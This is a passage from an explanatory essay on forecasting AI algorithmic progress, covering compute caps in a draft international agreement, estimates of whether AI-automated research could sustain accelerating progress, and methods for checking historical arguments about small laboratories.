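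The case for raising the forecast is that the past becomes a poorer guide. If each new scale of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, researchers whose compute stops growing at a high level may still have many unexplored methods to try. Forethought suggests that work at 10³² FLOP might turn up many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷. It supports the idea that larger scales offer more by noting that the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't.

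This second argument mainly makes the forecast less certain, but greater uncertainty can raise the average. A forecaster who was sure of 7-fold growth might come to think that 2-fold and 25-fold growth are equally likely. The geometric mean is still about 7, but the average is 13.5. To favour the higher figure, I would need evidence about the new methods, which the history of smaller models can't provide.

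The difference matters for proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would, after five years, match one that originally needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed instead halved every 13 months, the run would match one that originally needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought concludes that such a cap would work better than its supporters assumed, and that the case for also restricting research is weaker. It is more doubtful about plans to keep increasing compute while holding back better methods, since larger computers make those methods easier to notice.

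### Could automated research speed itself up?

The same uncertainty affects a larger dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more hardware or more people. Ho's article for Epoch AI first considers the case in which AI does all the research. In that case, doubling efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

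Ho thinks these estimates need two corrections in opposite directions. Many assume that efficiency triples each year. If it grows 10-fold instead, and research input grew as fast as people thought, the return is about twice as high. But the estimates also count gains from growing compute as gains from research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the gains that don't depend on scale are only about 9% a year, which would reduce the return to less than a tenth of the usual estimate. That is too large a reduction, because somebody had to invent the transformer before larger computers could increase its advantage.

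Ho considers runaway progress less likely than he did before he examined scale dependence. He gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that help at any scale, or improve training data and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow such an acceleration but probably not stop it.

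Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI, which does only part of the research, already sustains an acceleration. They conclude that it does if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient methods. They set the first to 1 and estimate the third at 6.5, which means that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then be above 1/6.5, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

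Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, so their reported productivity rose about 9% per point. The three numbers then multiply to 0.56. A 10% improvement in efficiency would lead to a further improvement of about 5.6%, then to progressively smaller ones.

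Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting these figures and different rates of algorithmic progress into their formula changes the answer a great deal:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Productivity gain of 4 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 1.4 |
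|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1.57-fold | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Only the most favourable combination in the table exceeds 1. Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is close to the middle row's result for a productivity gain of 1.4. The table assumes that research input grows threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is now growing faster than threefold a year, every figure in the table is too high.

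An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the increase would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. They report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

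Evidence from the nanoGPT speedrun suggests the opposite. AI agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may do better. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. That would mean a low λ in the idea production function.

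Automation may also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much compute as before. AI will probably help most with work that computers can check quickly, such as speeding up code, and less with designs that researchers can judge only after a large training run.

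### Checking a historical argument

The share of important AI methods that came from small laboratories is different from the chance that any one small laboratory will find such a method. Suppose five of the last six came from laboratories with fewer than 100 GPUs. If 2,000 such laboratories were looking, each had about a 0.25% chance of finding one, so this record does not show that a new laboratory of that size has a good chance of finding the next.

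A forecaster should ask whether the list of case studies could have included a method that failed in a large model or that researchers abandoned after a week. If the laboratories on the list left full-size tests to richer companies, a new laboratory with an idea may also need a partner to run those tests.

The next step is to recalculate the forecast with two or three alternatives to the choices that someone else could reasonably have made differently, such as the starting year, the old method used for comparison and the definition of an important method. This shows which choices matter. If the chance of a jump is 0.8% under one choice and 3.1% under another, and the same precautions make sense either way, there is no need to settle which is right. A forecast that ranges from 1.4-fold to 35-fold growth needs more work before anyone relies on it.

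The forecaster should also list what else was growing while the discoveries were made, especially compute and the number of researchers, and consider whether that growth will continue. The measure of progress may also not match the outcome people care about. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI tests favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and that records of work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on those tests imply. These records are also subject to selection bias, because employees decide which tasks to give to AI.

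Finally, a forecaster can try the same method in a simulated prediction like the ones Korzekwa described. Written forecasts make this much easier. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive gave a median date of around 2050. Because she had stated her assumptions, the blogger Scott Alexander could later argue that she had underestimated algorithmic progress and that her date may have been more than a decade too late.
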